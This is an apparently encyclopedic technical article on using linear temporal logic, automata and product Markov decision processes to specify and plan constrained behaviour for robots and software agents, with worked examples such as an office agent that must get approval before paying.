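# Temporal-logic specifications for constraining learned AI agents

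## Background: decision models and rules about sequences of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order of events. A formula combines basic statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the manager has approved" or "the robot is on the stairs", with the time operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Computer scientists began using LTL in the late 1970s to prove that programs behave correctly. Roboticists later adopted it to describe tasks, and researchers now also apply it to agents trained with machine learning, including language models that use software tools to send emails, change files or make payments.

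A learned agent has no list of instructions that its designer could read and correct. With a temporal-logic specification, the designer writes a rule separately from the learned part. A program translates the rule into a small automaton that follows each run step by step, and a planner, a training procedure or a run-time check uses the automaton to steer or stop the agent. How much assurance this gives depends on whether the model of the agent's world is right and whether the basic true-or-false statements are correct when the automaton receives them. Some rules cannot be translated at all, because nobody can name a finite set of such statements that captures them.

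### States, actions and labels

The standard model of an agent's world in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states, including one initial state; a finite set of actions; and, for every state s and action a, the probability that each state s′ comes next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

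In this example, a delivery robot starts at a dock and has to reach an office. At the dock it has two actions, the short way and the long way. The short way leads to the office with probability 0.9 and to a flight of stairs, where the robot falls, with probability 0.1. The long way always leads to a hallway. From the hallway the robot can go forward, which brings it to the office with probability 0.8 and leaves it in the hallway with probability 0.2. Once it is in the office or on the stairs, it can only stay there.

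A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action from what has happened so far. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, define it as a function from finite paths to actions. "Take the long way, then keep going forward" is a memoryless policy for the robot because it needs only the current state. A finite-memory policy also keeps track of which of finitely many modes it is in. Rules about order often require such memory. For example, an agent with an unpaid invoice should pay if approval arrived yesterday and wait if it did not. If the state does not record the approval, the policy's memory must.

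Fixing a policy removes every choice from the model, so only chance determines how a run unfolds. The satisfaction probability of a rule is then the probability that a run under the policy obeys it. For the rule "reach the office without touching the stairs", the satisfaction probability is 0.9 for the short way and 1 for the long way, although no fixed number of steps is sure to be enough to reach the office by the long way.

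Rules are built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are each true or false at every step. The robot example needs only two, *unsafe* and *goal*. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there, so the stairs get the label {unsafe}, the office gets {goal}, and the dock and the hallway both get the empty set ∅. The trace of a run is the sequence of these labels. If the robot goes from the dock to the hallway, fails once to leave it, and then reaches the office, the trace is ∅, ∅, ∅, {goal}, and {goal} at every step after that.

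Whether a run satisfies a formula depends only on the run's trace. Since the dock and the hallway have the same label, no formula over these two propositions can distinguish them, and a designer who cares about the difference has to add a proposition. Labels also work in continuous state spaces: *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a software tool that computes policies for systems such as drones and mobile robots, attaches them to box-shaped regions. All these models include the labelling. An agent that works from camera images, event logs or text has no such labelling, so someone has to build a component that decides which propositions are true. This task is called grounding, and errors in it can make a run appear to satisfy a formula that it violates, or the reverse.

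The task in an MDP is usually specified with a reward, a number for each state and action, and the policy should maximise the discounted sum of these numbers. Lacerda and colleagues call finding numbers that produce the intended behaviour "cumbersome and error-prone", and this is especially true when the task involves an order. *Topological Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Li and Fu, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit regions A, B and C and, if it visits D, must visit B before C. A temporal-logic formula states that order directly, and a program then turns the formula into something a planner can optimise.

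### The operators of LTL

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, argued that the prevailing notions of a correct program reduce to two ideas, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that some condition holds throughout the execution, for instance that two programs running side by side never enter their critical sections at once. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, as when an operating system grants every request. Earlier methods compared a program's input with its final output, so they were hard to apply to operating systems, which should not have a final output.

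Pnueli's two basic operators were "eventually" and "always". They are not enough to express a requirement in the same paper that if user A requests a resource before user B does, B should not receive it before A. *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) added the operator "until", which handles such cases. With "until", the logic is expressively complete, meaning it can express whatever first-order logic can express about points in time and their order.

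A trace is a sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, …, where each wᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. A proposition p holds at step i if p is in wᵢ, and "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) have their ordinary meanings. The temporal operators work as follows.

- *Next*, written X φ, holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1. "X goal" means that the robot will be in the office one step from now.
- *Until*, written φ U ψ, holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k, with k equal to i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k. "¬unsafe U goal" means that the robot reaches the office and is never on the stairs before that.
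- *Eventually*, written F φ, is short for "true U φ": φ holds now or at some later step.
- *Always*, written G φ, is short for ¬F¬φ: there is no step, now or later, at which φ fails.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Some papers write next, eventually and always as a circle, a diamond and a box.

An "until" formula is true only if the event on its right eventually occurs. "¬pay U approved" is therefore false on a trace where approval never comes, even if the agent never pays. A designer who considers that trace acceptable can use the weaker formula (¬pay U approved) ∨ G ¬pay, which logicians call "weak until". The condition on the left only has to hold before the step when the right-hand event occurs, so "¬pay U approved" is true if payment and approval first occur in the same step. The formula ¬pay U (approved ∧ ¬pay) rules out that case.

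A linear-time formula describes one run at a time, the run that actually happens, and this limits what it can express. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that in planning, a formula can require an action's precondition to be true whenever the action occurs. However, no formula can express that the action is *possible* whenever its precondition is true, because that is a claim about runs that might have happened. For the same reason, a formula cannot express a rule such as "the operator must at every moment be able to cancel" unless the designer adds a proposition that records whether the cancel button works.

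### Safety, liveness and good prefixes

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but in practice we can observe only a finite beginning of a trace, so it matters how much that beginning can establish. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite beginning of a trace a bad prefix for a formula if no infinite continuation satisfies the formula. A safety property is one for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. Their example is the rule that every message a system receives was previously sent. If the system receives a message that was not sent earlier, the trace up to that step is a bad prefix, because no later event can undo the violation.

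With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the formula. "F goal" is a liveness property because the robot may still reach the goal, however long it has taken so far. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The robot's task "¬unsafe U goal" splits into the safety property that the robot does not reach the stairs before the office and the liveness property that it eventually reaches the office.

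In planning, proof of success is often more useful than proof of failure. A good prefix for a formula is a finite sequence whose infinite continuations all satisfy the formula. A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. Equivalently, a formula is co-safe exactly when its negation is a safety property.

"Not unsafe until goal" is co-safe, because the step at which the robot enters the office completes a good prefix. "Approval, then payment", or ¬pay U (approved ∧ ¬pay ∧ F pay), is also co-safe. "Never unsafe, forever", or G ¬unsafe, is a safety property but is not co-safe, because the next step could always be unsafe and so no finite prefix guarantees success. Its violation, F unsafe, is co-safe, because the first unsafe step completes a good prefix for it. A planner can therefore handle the rule by minimising the probability of F unsafe.

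| Rule | Formula | Can a finite beginning prove success? | Can a finite beginning prove violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe until goal | ¬unsafe U goal | Yes, always | Only if *unsafe* comes before *goal* |
| Approval, then payment | ¬pay U (approved ∧ ¬pay ∧ F pay) | Yes, always | Only if a payment comes without earlier approval |
| No payment before approval; never paying is fine | (¬pay U approved) ∨ G ¬pay | Only if approval comes | Yes, always |
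| Never unsafe | G ¬unsafe | No | Yes, always |
| Safe at steps 0, 1 and 2 | safe ∧ X safe ∧ X X safe | Yes, always | Yes, always |
| Recharge again and again | G F recharge | No | No |

The rule in the third row, "do not pay before approval", is probably the most common kind of rule people want for software agents. Under the natural reading, an agent that never pays complies, so the rule is a safety property and falls outside the co-safe fragment. A check that blocks forbidden payments can still enforce it, but a planner that requires a definite point of success has to combine the rule with a task that finishes.

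One can recognise most co-safe formulas by their form. In the version that Badings and colleagues give, the grammar of syntactically co-safe LTL is

φ ::= true | p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is any atomic proposition. Negation may stand only directly in front of a proposition. "Eventually" is available, as true U φ. "Always" is not, Li and Fu note, and the restriction on negation is what keeps it out, because otherwise ¬F¬φ would bring it back.

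Some co-safe formulas fall outside the grammar, but each has an equivalent formula inside it. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) gives a new proof that the matching grammar for safety can express every safety property definable in LTL, and the same holds for co-safety. The benefit of the grammar is that a reader can confirm that a formula is co-safe just by checking its operators. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, a result that Kupferman and Vardi credit to Sistla, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They prove that deciding co-safety is also PSPACE-complete when the property is given as an automaton.

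### Deadlines and runs that end

"Never unsafe" becomes provable once it is limited to a fixed number of steps. For a deadline of K steps, the designer writes "safe now, and safe at the next step, and safe at the one after", with up to K nested uses of X. The resulting formula is in the co-safe grammar, and Badings and colleagues list it among the common specifications that their tool accepts. It is a weaker requirement than the unbounded rule, since a robot that first becomes unsafe at step K + 1 still satisfies it.

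The alternative is to let the run end and evaluate the formula over a finite trace. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) keeps the syntax of LTL but changes what formulas mean at the end of the trace. In De Giacomo and Vardi's version, the right-hand side of an "until" must come true no later than the last step. X φ is false at the last step because no step follows it, and G φ means that φ holds from now to the end. A rule such as "never unsafe" is therefore either satisfied or violated when the run stops. This is often the natural reading for an agent that works in episodes, such as one customer request or one delivery.

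A specification can also include a proposition that marks the end of a run. If *end* is true at the last step, the formula ¬unsafe U (¬unsafe ∧ end) expresses "never unsafe during this run" within the co-safe grammar. More generally, *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* proves that, over finite traces, the co-safe fragment of LTL defines exactly the same sets of traces as full LTL.

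Satisfying a formula on a finite trace is a weaker guarantee than having a good prefix, which ensures that every continuation satisfies the formula. A finite trace that satisfies G ¬unsafe shows only that nothing unsafe has happened so far, and the next step could violate the formula. The finite-trace reading is therefore appropriate only when the run has ended.

A formula can also mean different things on infinite and finite traces, and De Giacomo and Vardi complain that the AI literature had paid little attention to this. On an infinite trace, G F recharge requires the robot to recharge infinitely often. On a finite trace, every step, including the last one, must have a recharge at or after it, so the formula means only that the robot is recharging at the last step. F G recharge means on an infinite trace that the robot at some point starts recharging and never stops, but on a finite trace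 it also means only that the robot is recharging at the last step. The conditional rule G (request → F answer) keeps its meaning on finite traces, where it requires every request to get an answer by the end of the run.

LTLf also cannot count in cycles. For example, no LTLf formula holds on exactly the traces of even length, although a two-state automaton can recognise them. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a richer logic that can express such properties and whose basic reasoning problems are in the same complexity class. Rules about approvals, goals and forbidden zones seldom need this kind of counting.

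### An automaton built by hand

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is what turns a formula into something a program can run. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them accepting, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of a current state and a label. For every co-safe formula there is a DFA that accepts exactly the good prefixes. Lacerda and colleagues illustrate this with the formula

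(¬a U b) ∧ (¬a U c)

over three propositions. Read a as "the agent pays", b as "the manager approves" and c as "the finance office approves". The agent may not pay until the manager has approved, it may not pay until the finance office has approved, and both approvals must come.

The construction needs one rule, which Kupferman and Vardi include in their translation from formulas to automata. φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. Under this rule, the current label determines the status of the obligation ¬a U b. If the label contains b, the agent has met the obligation. If it contains neither a nor b, the obligation carries over unchanged to the next step. If it contains a but not b, the agent has permanently broken the obligation. The same holds for ¬a U c, with c in place of b.

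Each of the two obligations can be met, open or broken, which gives nine combinations. The formula requires both obligations to be met, so the five combinations with a broken obligation are merged into a single state, *failed*. The other four are *start* (both open), *b seen* (only the finance office's approval is missing), *c seen* (only the manager's approval is missing) and *accepted* (both met). The three propositions give eight possible labels.

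| Label at this step | From *start* to | From *b seen* to | From *c seen* to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | start | b seen | c seen |
| {a} | failed | failed | failed |
| {b} | b seen | b seen | accepted |
| {c} | c seen | accepted | c seen |
| {a, b} | failed | failed | accepted |
| {a, c} | failed | accepted | failed |
| {b, c} | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| {a, b, c} | accepted | accepted | accepted |

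All eight labels lead from *accepted* back to *accepted*, because no later event can undo a good prefix. They also all lead from *failed* back to *failed*.

On the trace ∅, {b}, ∅, {c}, {a}, the automaton stays in *start*, moves to *b seen*, stays there, moves to *accepted* on the fourth label, and remains there when the payment comes. The first four labels are the shortest good prefix. On the trace ∅, {b}, {a}, it ends in *failed* because the agent paid with one approval still missing. The entries for {a, b} and {a, c} show an edge case of "until", in which a payment passes if it comes in the same step as the last missing approval. An auditor might object, in which case the designer would replace b with (b ∧ ¬a) and c with (c ∧ ¬a) in the formula.

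Checking a formula one label at a time can detect a violation late when the formula contains a hidden contradiction. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)). Since q and ¬q cannot both hold at the next step, the formula is equivalent to G p, and any step without p violates it. However, the step rule carries "q and not q" forward as an open obligation, so the contradiction surfaces one step later. If the check has to stop an agent in time, this delay may mean that it reports a payment instead of blocking it. Kupferman and Vardi do not expect such formulas to be common in practice. A translation that tests whether the remaining obligations can still be satisfied avoids the delay but requires more computation.

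Software can build these tables for real tasks. Badings and colleagues, for instance, use an existing program called Spot. The tables' size is a more serious concern. In the approval example, each additional approval doubles the number of combinations, so a payment that needs n approvals leads to 2ⁿ + 1 states, or 1,025 for ten approvals. In the worst case, the number of states grows much faster. Kupferman and Vardi constructed co-safe formulas around the requirement that the n bits after a marker repeat some block of n bits from before it. The formula's length grows only with the square of n, but an automaton has to track which of the 2ⁿ possible blocks have already appeared, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of blocks. A larger automaton directly increases a planner's work, because the planner uses a product MDP that pairs every state of the agent's world with every state of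 the automaton.

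## Planning for a temporal goal with a known model (1985–2014)

The product MDP comes from program verification. By the early 1980s, computer scientists knew that randomised programs could solve some distributed computing problems that no deterministic program can, and they needed ways to prove randomised programs correct. *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) models them as Markov chains with added nondeterministic states. In an ordinary state, the next state is random, with known probabilities. In a nondeterministic state, a *scheduler* selects the next state and may use the whole history to do so. The scheduler represents whatever the programmer does not control, such as which process the computer runs next. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) uses the same model and calls a program correct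 if it satisfies its LTL formula with probability 1 under every scheduler.

A scheduler is the same mathematical object as a policy. A verifier looks for the worst scheduler, but if the choices belong to an agent, a planner can use nearly the same algorithm to look for the best one. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) analysed the worst-case probability of reaching a set of goal states. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) credits Vardi with connecting such results to LTL by combining the model with an automaton for the formula and then analysing reachability in the combined model.

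PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, made these algorithms available as software. It takes a model and a formula and computes the probability that the formula holds. Its developers started work in Birmingham in 1998 and published the first official release in 2001, according to a history by the PRISM team (2024). Version 4.0, from 2011, could also output the scheduler that attains the best or worst probability, which a planner needs. The tool is still in active development, and PRISM's website (2026) lists fixes and extensions to this function in version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026.

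Control engineers and roboticists took up temporal logic in the same years. *Incremental Control Synthesis in Probabilistic Environments with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ulusoy, Wongpiromsarn and Belta, 2012) considers a car at a pedestrian crossing. The car must reach the far end without first sharing a cell of the road with a pedestrian, which is a co-safe formula of the form ¬collision U end. The pedestrians move at random, and the planner computes the driving policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

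### The product and its accepting states

The method starts from an MDP with labelling function L and a co-safe formula φ. A program first translates φ into a DFA with transition function δ, as in the table for the two approvals. It then builds the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a world state s and an automaton state q. The agent has the same actions as before, and the transition probabilities are

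P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The agent's action and chance determine the next world state s′, and the automaton then reads the label of s′ and updates its state. The automaton also reads the label of the initial world state, so it has already taken one step when the product starts. Since the automaton is deterministic, every path through the world corresponds to exactly one path through the product, and the two have the same probability.

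The DFA accepts exactly the good prefixes of φ, so a run satisfies φ if and only if its path in the product reaches a state whose second component is accepting. The highest probability of satisfying φ in the original MDP thus equals the highest probability of reaching such a state in the product. This reduces a question about the order of events to a reachability problem, which standard MDP algorithms could already solve.

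One of these algorithms is value iteration. It assigns each product state a number V(s, q), which starts at 1 for accepting states and at 0 for all others. It then sweeps through the non-accepting states again and again and applies the update

V(s, q) ← max over actions a of the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · V(s′, δ(q, L(s′))).

After k sweeps, V(s, q) is the maximum probability of reaching acceptance within k steps. The values never decrease from one sweep to the next and approach the true maximum from below.

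Reachability problems always have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In the product, this policy is memoryless and maps each state (s, q) to an action. To follow it in the world, the agent has to run the automaton as it acts and remember q, because s alone does not determine the action. The same policy therefore has finite memory in the world, with one mode for each automaton state.

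### An agent that needs approval

Suppose an office agent may not act until it has approval, and must eventually act. The formula for this is (¬act U approved) ∧ F act. The agent's world has four states, *waiting*, *granted*, *refused* and *acted*. *Granted* is labeled {approved}, *acted* is labeled {act}, and the other two have the empty label. In *waiting* the agent can ask or act. Asking leads to *granted* with probability 0.7 and to *refused* with probability 0.2. With probability 0.1 nobody answers, and the agent remains in *waiting*. In *granted* and *refused* it can only act, or do nothing and stay there. Acting always leads to *acted*, which the agent never leaves.

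The automaton also has four states: *start*, *approval seen*, *accepted* and *failed*. Of the sixteen possible pairs, the agent can reach only five.

| World state, automaton state | Best probability of acceptance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *acted*, *accepted* | 1 | The trace so far is a good prefix |
| *granted*, *approval seen* | 1 | The agent can act at the next step |
| *acted*, *failed* | 0 | The agent acted without approval |
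| *refused*, *start* | 0 | Approval can no longer come |
| *waiting*, *start* | x | Depends on the answer to the request |

The fourth row shows what the model adds to the automaton. After a refusal, the automaton is still in *start*, because the trace has not violated the formula and a continuation with an approval would satisfy it. Only the model's transition probabilities show that no such continuation will occur.

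PRISM finds the states with a maximum probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 by analysing the graph of the model before it does any arithmetic. In this example that settles every row except the last. If the agent acts at once in *waiting*, it moves to (*acted*, *failed*), so acting first scores 0. If it asks, its chance of success is 0.7 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 + 0.1 · x. Asking is better, so

x = 0.7 + 0.1x, which gives 0.9x = 0.7 and x = 7/9, or about 0.778.

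Value iteration starts with x = 0 and produces 0.7, then 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.77, then 0.777. These are the probabilities of success with at most one, two and three requests. Each sweep cuts the remaining error to a tenth. The limit is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 7/9, the share of final answers that are grants.

Convergence can be much slower. If each request had a chance of 0.007 of a grant, 0.002 of a refusal and 0.991 of no answer, x would still be 7/9, but the first sweep would give only 0.007. A program that stops once a sweep changes the value by less than 0.01 would return that 0.007, which is a valid lower bound on the satisfaction probability but almost useless as an estimate.

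In (*granted*, *approval seen*), doing nothing has the same value as acting, 1, because the agent can still act later. But an agent that does nothing at every step never satisfies the formula. When reading a policy off these values, the planner must therefore choose a maximum-value action that also leads towards acceptance.

The other trap arises after a refusal. In (*refused*, *start*), both actions have value 0, so maximising the satisfaction probability does not favour stopping over acting without permission. A policy that stops after a refusal and one that acts anyway both score 7/9. To exclude the second policy, the designer needs another objective, such as minimising the probability of ever acting without approval.

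In this world the state records the approval, so the agent doesn't need extra memory. If approval were a message that was true for only one step, after which the agent returned to *waiting*, the agent would need the automaton state to know whether to ask or to act.

### Tasks that arrive during execution

If an agent can complete its task with probability 1, many policies may achieve this, and the designer will usually want the fastest or cheapest. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2014), in *Optimal and Dynamic Planning for Markov Decision Processes with Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, give every action a cost and minimise the expected total cost up to the first good prefix. The product MDP again reduces this to the standard problem of reaching an accepting state at minimum expected cost. They added the method to PRISM and used it on a mobile robot in a public area of their computer science building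 in Birmingham.

The robot's map has 20 nodes, and the cost of a move is the distance between nodes. Moves can fail. For example, the action "go to 11" from node 13 ends at node 11 with probability 0.85, at node 12 with probability 0.1 and at node 14 with probability 0.05. Users can add tasks while the robot is moving. Each task has its own automaton, so a product state has the form (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where qᵢ tracks progress on task i. When a new task arrives, the planner adds its automaton and rebuilds the product from the robot's current state, keeping the progress on old tasks. Finished tasks drop out because the automaton of a co-safe formula stays in its accepting state once it reaches it, and so no longer distinguishes any states.

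In the demonstration, the robot began at node 0 with the task of visiting nodes 3 and 18 in either order. It went to 3 and then set off for 18. On the way it received the task "visit 9 and afterwards 14", written F (v9 ∧ F v14), and turned back because 9 was close. At node 14 it received a third task, to avoid node 8 until it reached node 0, written ¬v8 U v0. It visited 18 first because that was nearer, then headed for 0. An obstacle diverted it to node 12 instead of 11. The robot did not need a new plan because its policy already specified an action for every state it might reach. It continued from 12, avoided node 8 and finished.

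The product for the first task had 75 states, close to the maximum of 80 (20 nodes times four automaton states). It had 110 states after each of the two later tasks was added. A product built for all three tasks at the outset had 394. Computing a policy took 0.05 or 0.06 seconds in the incremental runs and 0.29 seconds for the combined task. Planning incrementally can produce worse routes, however, because a planner given all the tasks in advance can combine them better than one given them along the way.

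Lacerda and colleagues assume that the tasks do not conflict. If a new task is incompatible with an old one, the planner finds no policy for the conjunction, which reveals the conflict but does not resolve it. Their cost measure assigns infinite cost to any run that never satisfies the formula, so the minimum expected cost can be finite only if the task is achievable with probability 1. The approval task does not meet this condition. Even its best policy fails with probability 2/9, so every policy has infinite expected cost.

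### Rules that are never finished

The reduction to reachability depends on good prefixes, so it does not apply directly to a rule such as G F recharge, which has none. An automaton for such a rule has to read the whole infinite trace, and it accepts or rejects according to which states it visits infinitely often. The simplest kind, a Büchi automaton, accepts if at least one of those states is an accepting state.

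The product construction needs an automaton whose next state depends only on its current state and the label, but deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some temporal-logic rules. The standard example is F G recharge, which means "from some step on, always recharging". A nondeterministic automaton can recognise this rule by guessing the step from which the robot will never stop recharging. In a random world the correct guess depends on events that have not happened yet, so a planner cannot make it.

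Vardi's reduction for full LTL therefore uses deterministic Rabin automata. Each automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. The planner searches the product for *end components*, groups of states in which some policy can keep the run forever while visiting every state infinitely often. It keeps those that meet the Rabin condition and then maximises the probability of reaching one of them. Planning for a co-safe formula also ends with reachability, but it doesn't need this analysis of infinite behaviour to find the set to reach. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2017) finds the same division in models with general state spaces, where a wide class of such properties reduces either to reachability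 or to repeated reachability.

Once the automaton exists, the remaining analysis is tractable. Beauquier proved that, in a finite MDP, some memoryless policy maximises the probability of visiting a given set infinitely often, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Translating the formula into an automaton is the slow step. Vardi's original upper bound on the running time was triply exponential in the length of the formula, and a shortcut that would have removed one exponential turned out to contain an error. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis lowered the bound to doubly exponential in the formula and quadratic in the size of the program. They also proved that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. They note that programs tend to be large and specifications short, which makes the bound less severe than it looks.

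Restricting the formula to the co-safe fragment simplifies the algorithm and gives the task a definite end, but the automaton can still be large, as it is for the formulas about repeated blocks of bits. If a task has no end, its total cost may grow without limit. Researchers studying robots that patrol a building forever therefore minimise a long-run average, such as the average cost between two visits to a chosen location.

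### What the result assumes and how fast it grows

The figure 7/9 follows mathematically from the model, and it describes the real agent only as accurately as the model does. If managers actually grant 50% of requests and refuse 40%, the true satisfaction probability is 5/9. Asking is still the best action in this small example, but in a larger model a wrong probability can also make the planner choose the wrong policy.

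Grounding errors matter just as much. If the component that reads the manager's emails marks "I will look at it tomorrow" as an approval, the automaton moves to *approval seen*, the agent acts and the run wrongly counts as a success. The method also requires a finite set of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in. Ulusoy and colleagues explicitly assume that their car knows the exact position of every pedestrian at every step.

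The size of the product is at most the number of world states times the number of automaton states. Programs generate only the pairs reachable from the start, which were five of sixteen in the approval example. But both factors can grow exponentially. Each separate task in the formula multiplies the total by the size of its automaton, so ten tasks with three-state automata can make the product 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as large as the world model.

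The number of states in the world model grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the world. Lacerda and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries a water bottle between two locations. The robot can be in two positions and the bottle in four conditions (at either location, held by the robot or broken), which makes eight states. With ten bottles, there would be 2 · 4¹⁰ states, about 2.1 million, before the planner adds any formula.

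Other moving agents have the same effect. The car and five pedestrians on a road of five cells have up to 5⁶ = 15,625 joint positions. To reduce the work, Ulusoy and colleagues first plan against only a few pedestrians. They then fix the resulting policy and compute its probability of satisfying the specification with all the pedestrians present, which takes less computation than planning because no choices remain. If the probability is too low, they add another pedestrian and plan again. A user can stop early and still have a policy with a known satisfaction probability.

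*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2018) addresses this growth for teams of robots. It chains the robots' individual products together instead of building one joint model, and adds a transition that hands the remaining tasks to the next robot. The method assumes that every task needs only one robot and that no task depends on another. It also ignores physical interference between robots, for example in a narrow corridor.

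### Models built from samples

The planner needs transition probabilities, which can come from experience for a robot on a map. Lacerda and colleagues use the robot's own records to estimate how likely it is to get through each connection at a given time of day, and robots have operated with such models for a combined total of more than eight months. In a continuous world, such as a drone's, there is no finite list of states for which to keep records.

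DARSY, a tool that Badings and colleagues published in November 2026, builds a finite model for systems of this kind without their equations. It needs a simulator and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two nearby starting points can end up under the same action and random disturbance. The tool divides the relevant region into boxes, each with a single label, and simulates many transitions from the centre of each box under every action. It draws a ball around each simulated end point, using the Lipschitz constant to make the ball large enough to contain the end points from everywhere else in the starting box. To bound the probability of moving to a particular box, it counts the balls entirely inside that box for the lower bound and the balls that at least touch it for the upper bound, and corrects for the limited number of samples.

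The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The tool combines it with the DFA of the formula and runs value iteration, except that for each action it uses the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. Leaving the region counts as failure. Since the values start at 0 and rise, stopping early can only make the result too low. The tool outputs a policy and a lower bound on the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. In the published experiments, the bound holds with at least 99.9% confidence.

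In one test, the formula requires a simulated vehicle to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area and, if it gets wet, to cross a carpet before reaching the goal. The vehicle starts in the wet area, and the computed policy steers it over the carpet first. With 10,000 samples for each pair of box and action, the lower bound is 0.937. The model has 901 states, and the whole computation takes about four seconds on a laptop.

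In a harder test, a car must rock its way up a hill, which takes many steps and lets small uncertainties add up. The lower bound was 0.055 with 1,000 samples per pair, 0.770 with 10,000 and 0.974 with 100,000. The policy reached the goal in all 1,000 trial simulations at each sample size, so the low bounds arose because the tool could prove little from the data, not because the car drove badly. Reaching 0.974 required about 75 billion simulated transitions, even though the system has only two state variables. In one temperature-control test, even 100,000 samples per pair gave a bound of 0.000. Refining the model to also bound the probability of moving into groups of boxes raised it to 0.738.

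The bound is valid only if the Lipschitz constant is large enough. If it is too small, the balls miss some of the possible end points, and the true transition probabilities may lie outside the computed ranges. The bound also applies only to the system that produced the samples, so if that was a simulator, the guarantee does not cover any difference between the simulator and the physical machine.

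## Wrong probabilities and broken assumptions (2012–2024)

The office agent's success probability of 7/9 holds only if the numbers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in its model are right, and a designer usually has to estimate them from a limited number of past cases. A robust policy's guarantee holds for every value the designer considers possible. Researchers also use "robust" for a separate problem. Many specifications have the form "if the environment behaves in a certain way, the agent does its task", but the environment may not behave that way. Methods for uncertain probabilities change the model, while robust LTL changes how a formula is evaluated. Neither helps if the automaton receives a wrong proposition, such as an approval that nobody gave.

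### Ranges instead of numbers

A robust MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but it replaces the single transition function with an *uncertainty set* of all the transition functions that the designer considers possible. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a game. The agent picks actions, and an imaginary opponent called *nature* picks transition probabilities from the set to make the agent's result as bad as possible. The agent's best policy in this game is the robust policy. Its value is a lower bound on its probability of satisfying the specification under every transition function in the set.

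In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the probabilities can take any values within those bounds that add up to 1. The usual definition requires a lower bound above 0 for every transition that exists, so that all allowed transition functions share the same graph. A planner uses this graph to find the states from which acceptance is impossible or certain. Without the requirement, those states could differ depending on which probabilities are chosen.

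The intervals often come from data. If an approver granted a certain share of n past requests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) on either side of that share, and the true probability lies within the margin with at least 1 − δ confidence. With 75 requests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.157. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 requests.

### Two approvers

Suppose the office agent can now choose between two approvers, and a refusal from either is final. The first approver grants a request with probability 0.6 to 0.7, refuses with probability 0.2 to 0.3, and gives no answer with probability 0.1, in which case the agent can ask again. The second grants a request with probability exactly 0.72 and otherwise refuses. The task is still to act eventually, but only after approval.

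Robust value iteration works on the product MDP like the ordinary version, but with a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s, q) ← max over actions a of the min over allowed P(s, a, ·) of the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · V(s′, δ(q, L(s′))).

For intervals, a program can find the minimum by sorting the next states by value. When the agent asks the first approver, the possible next states are *refused*, with value 0, *waiting*, with a value in between, and *granted*, with value 1. The program first gives each state its lower bound on probability, which is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 respectively. It then adds the remaining 0.1 to the state with the lowest value, up to that state's upper bound, before moving to the next lowest. Here the whole remainder goes to *refused*, whose probability rises to 0.3. In the worst case, the first approver therefore grants with probability 0.6, and the value x of asking repeatedly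 satisfies x = 0.6 + 0.1x, so x = 2/3.

| Approver | Satisfaction probability with the original numbers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| First, asked until an answer comes | 7/9, about 0.778 | 2/3, about 0.667 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A planner that uses the original probabilities picks the first approver, and a robust planner picks the second. Mixing the two does not help in the worst case. If the agent asks the first approver and asks the second only when the first doesn't answer, its worst-case probability is 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.72 = 0.672.

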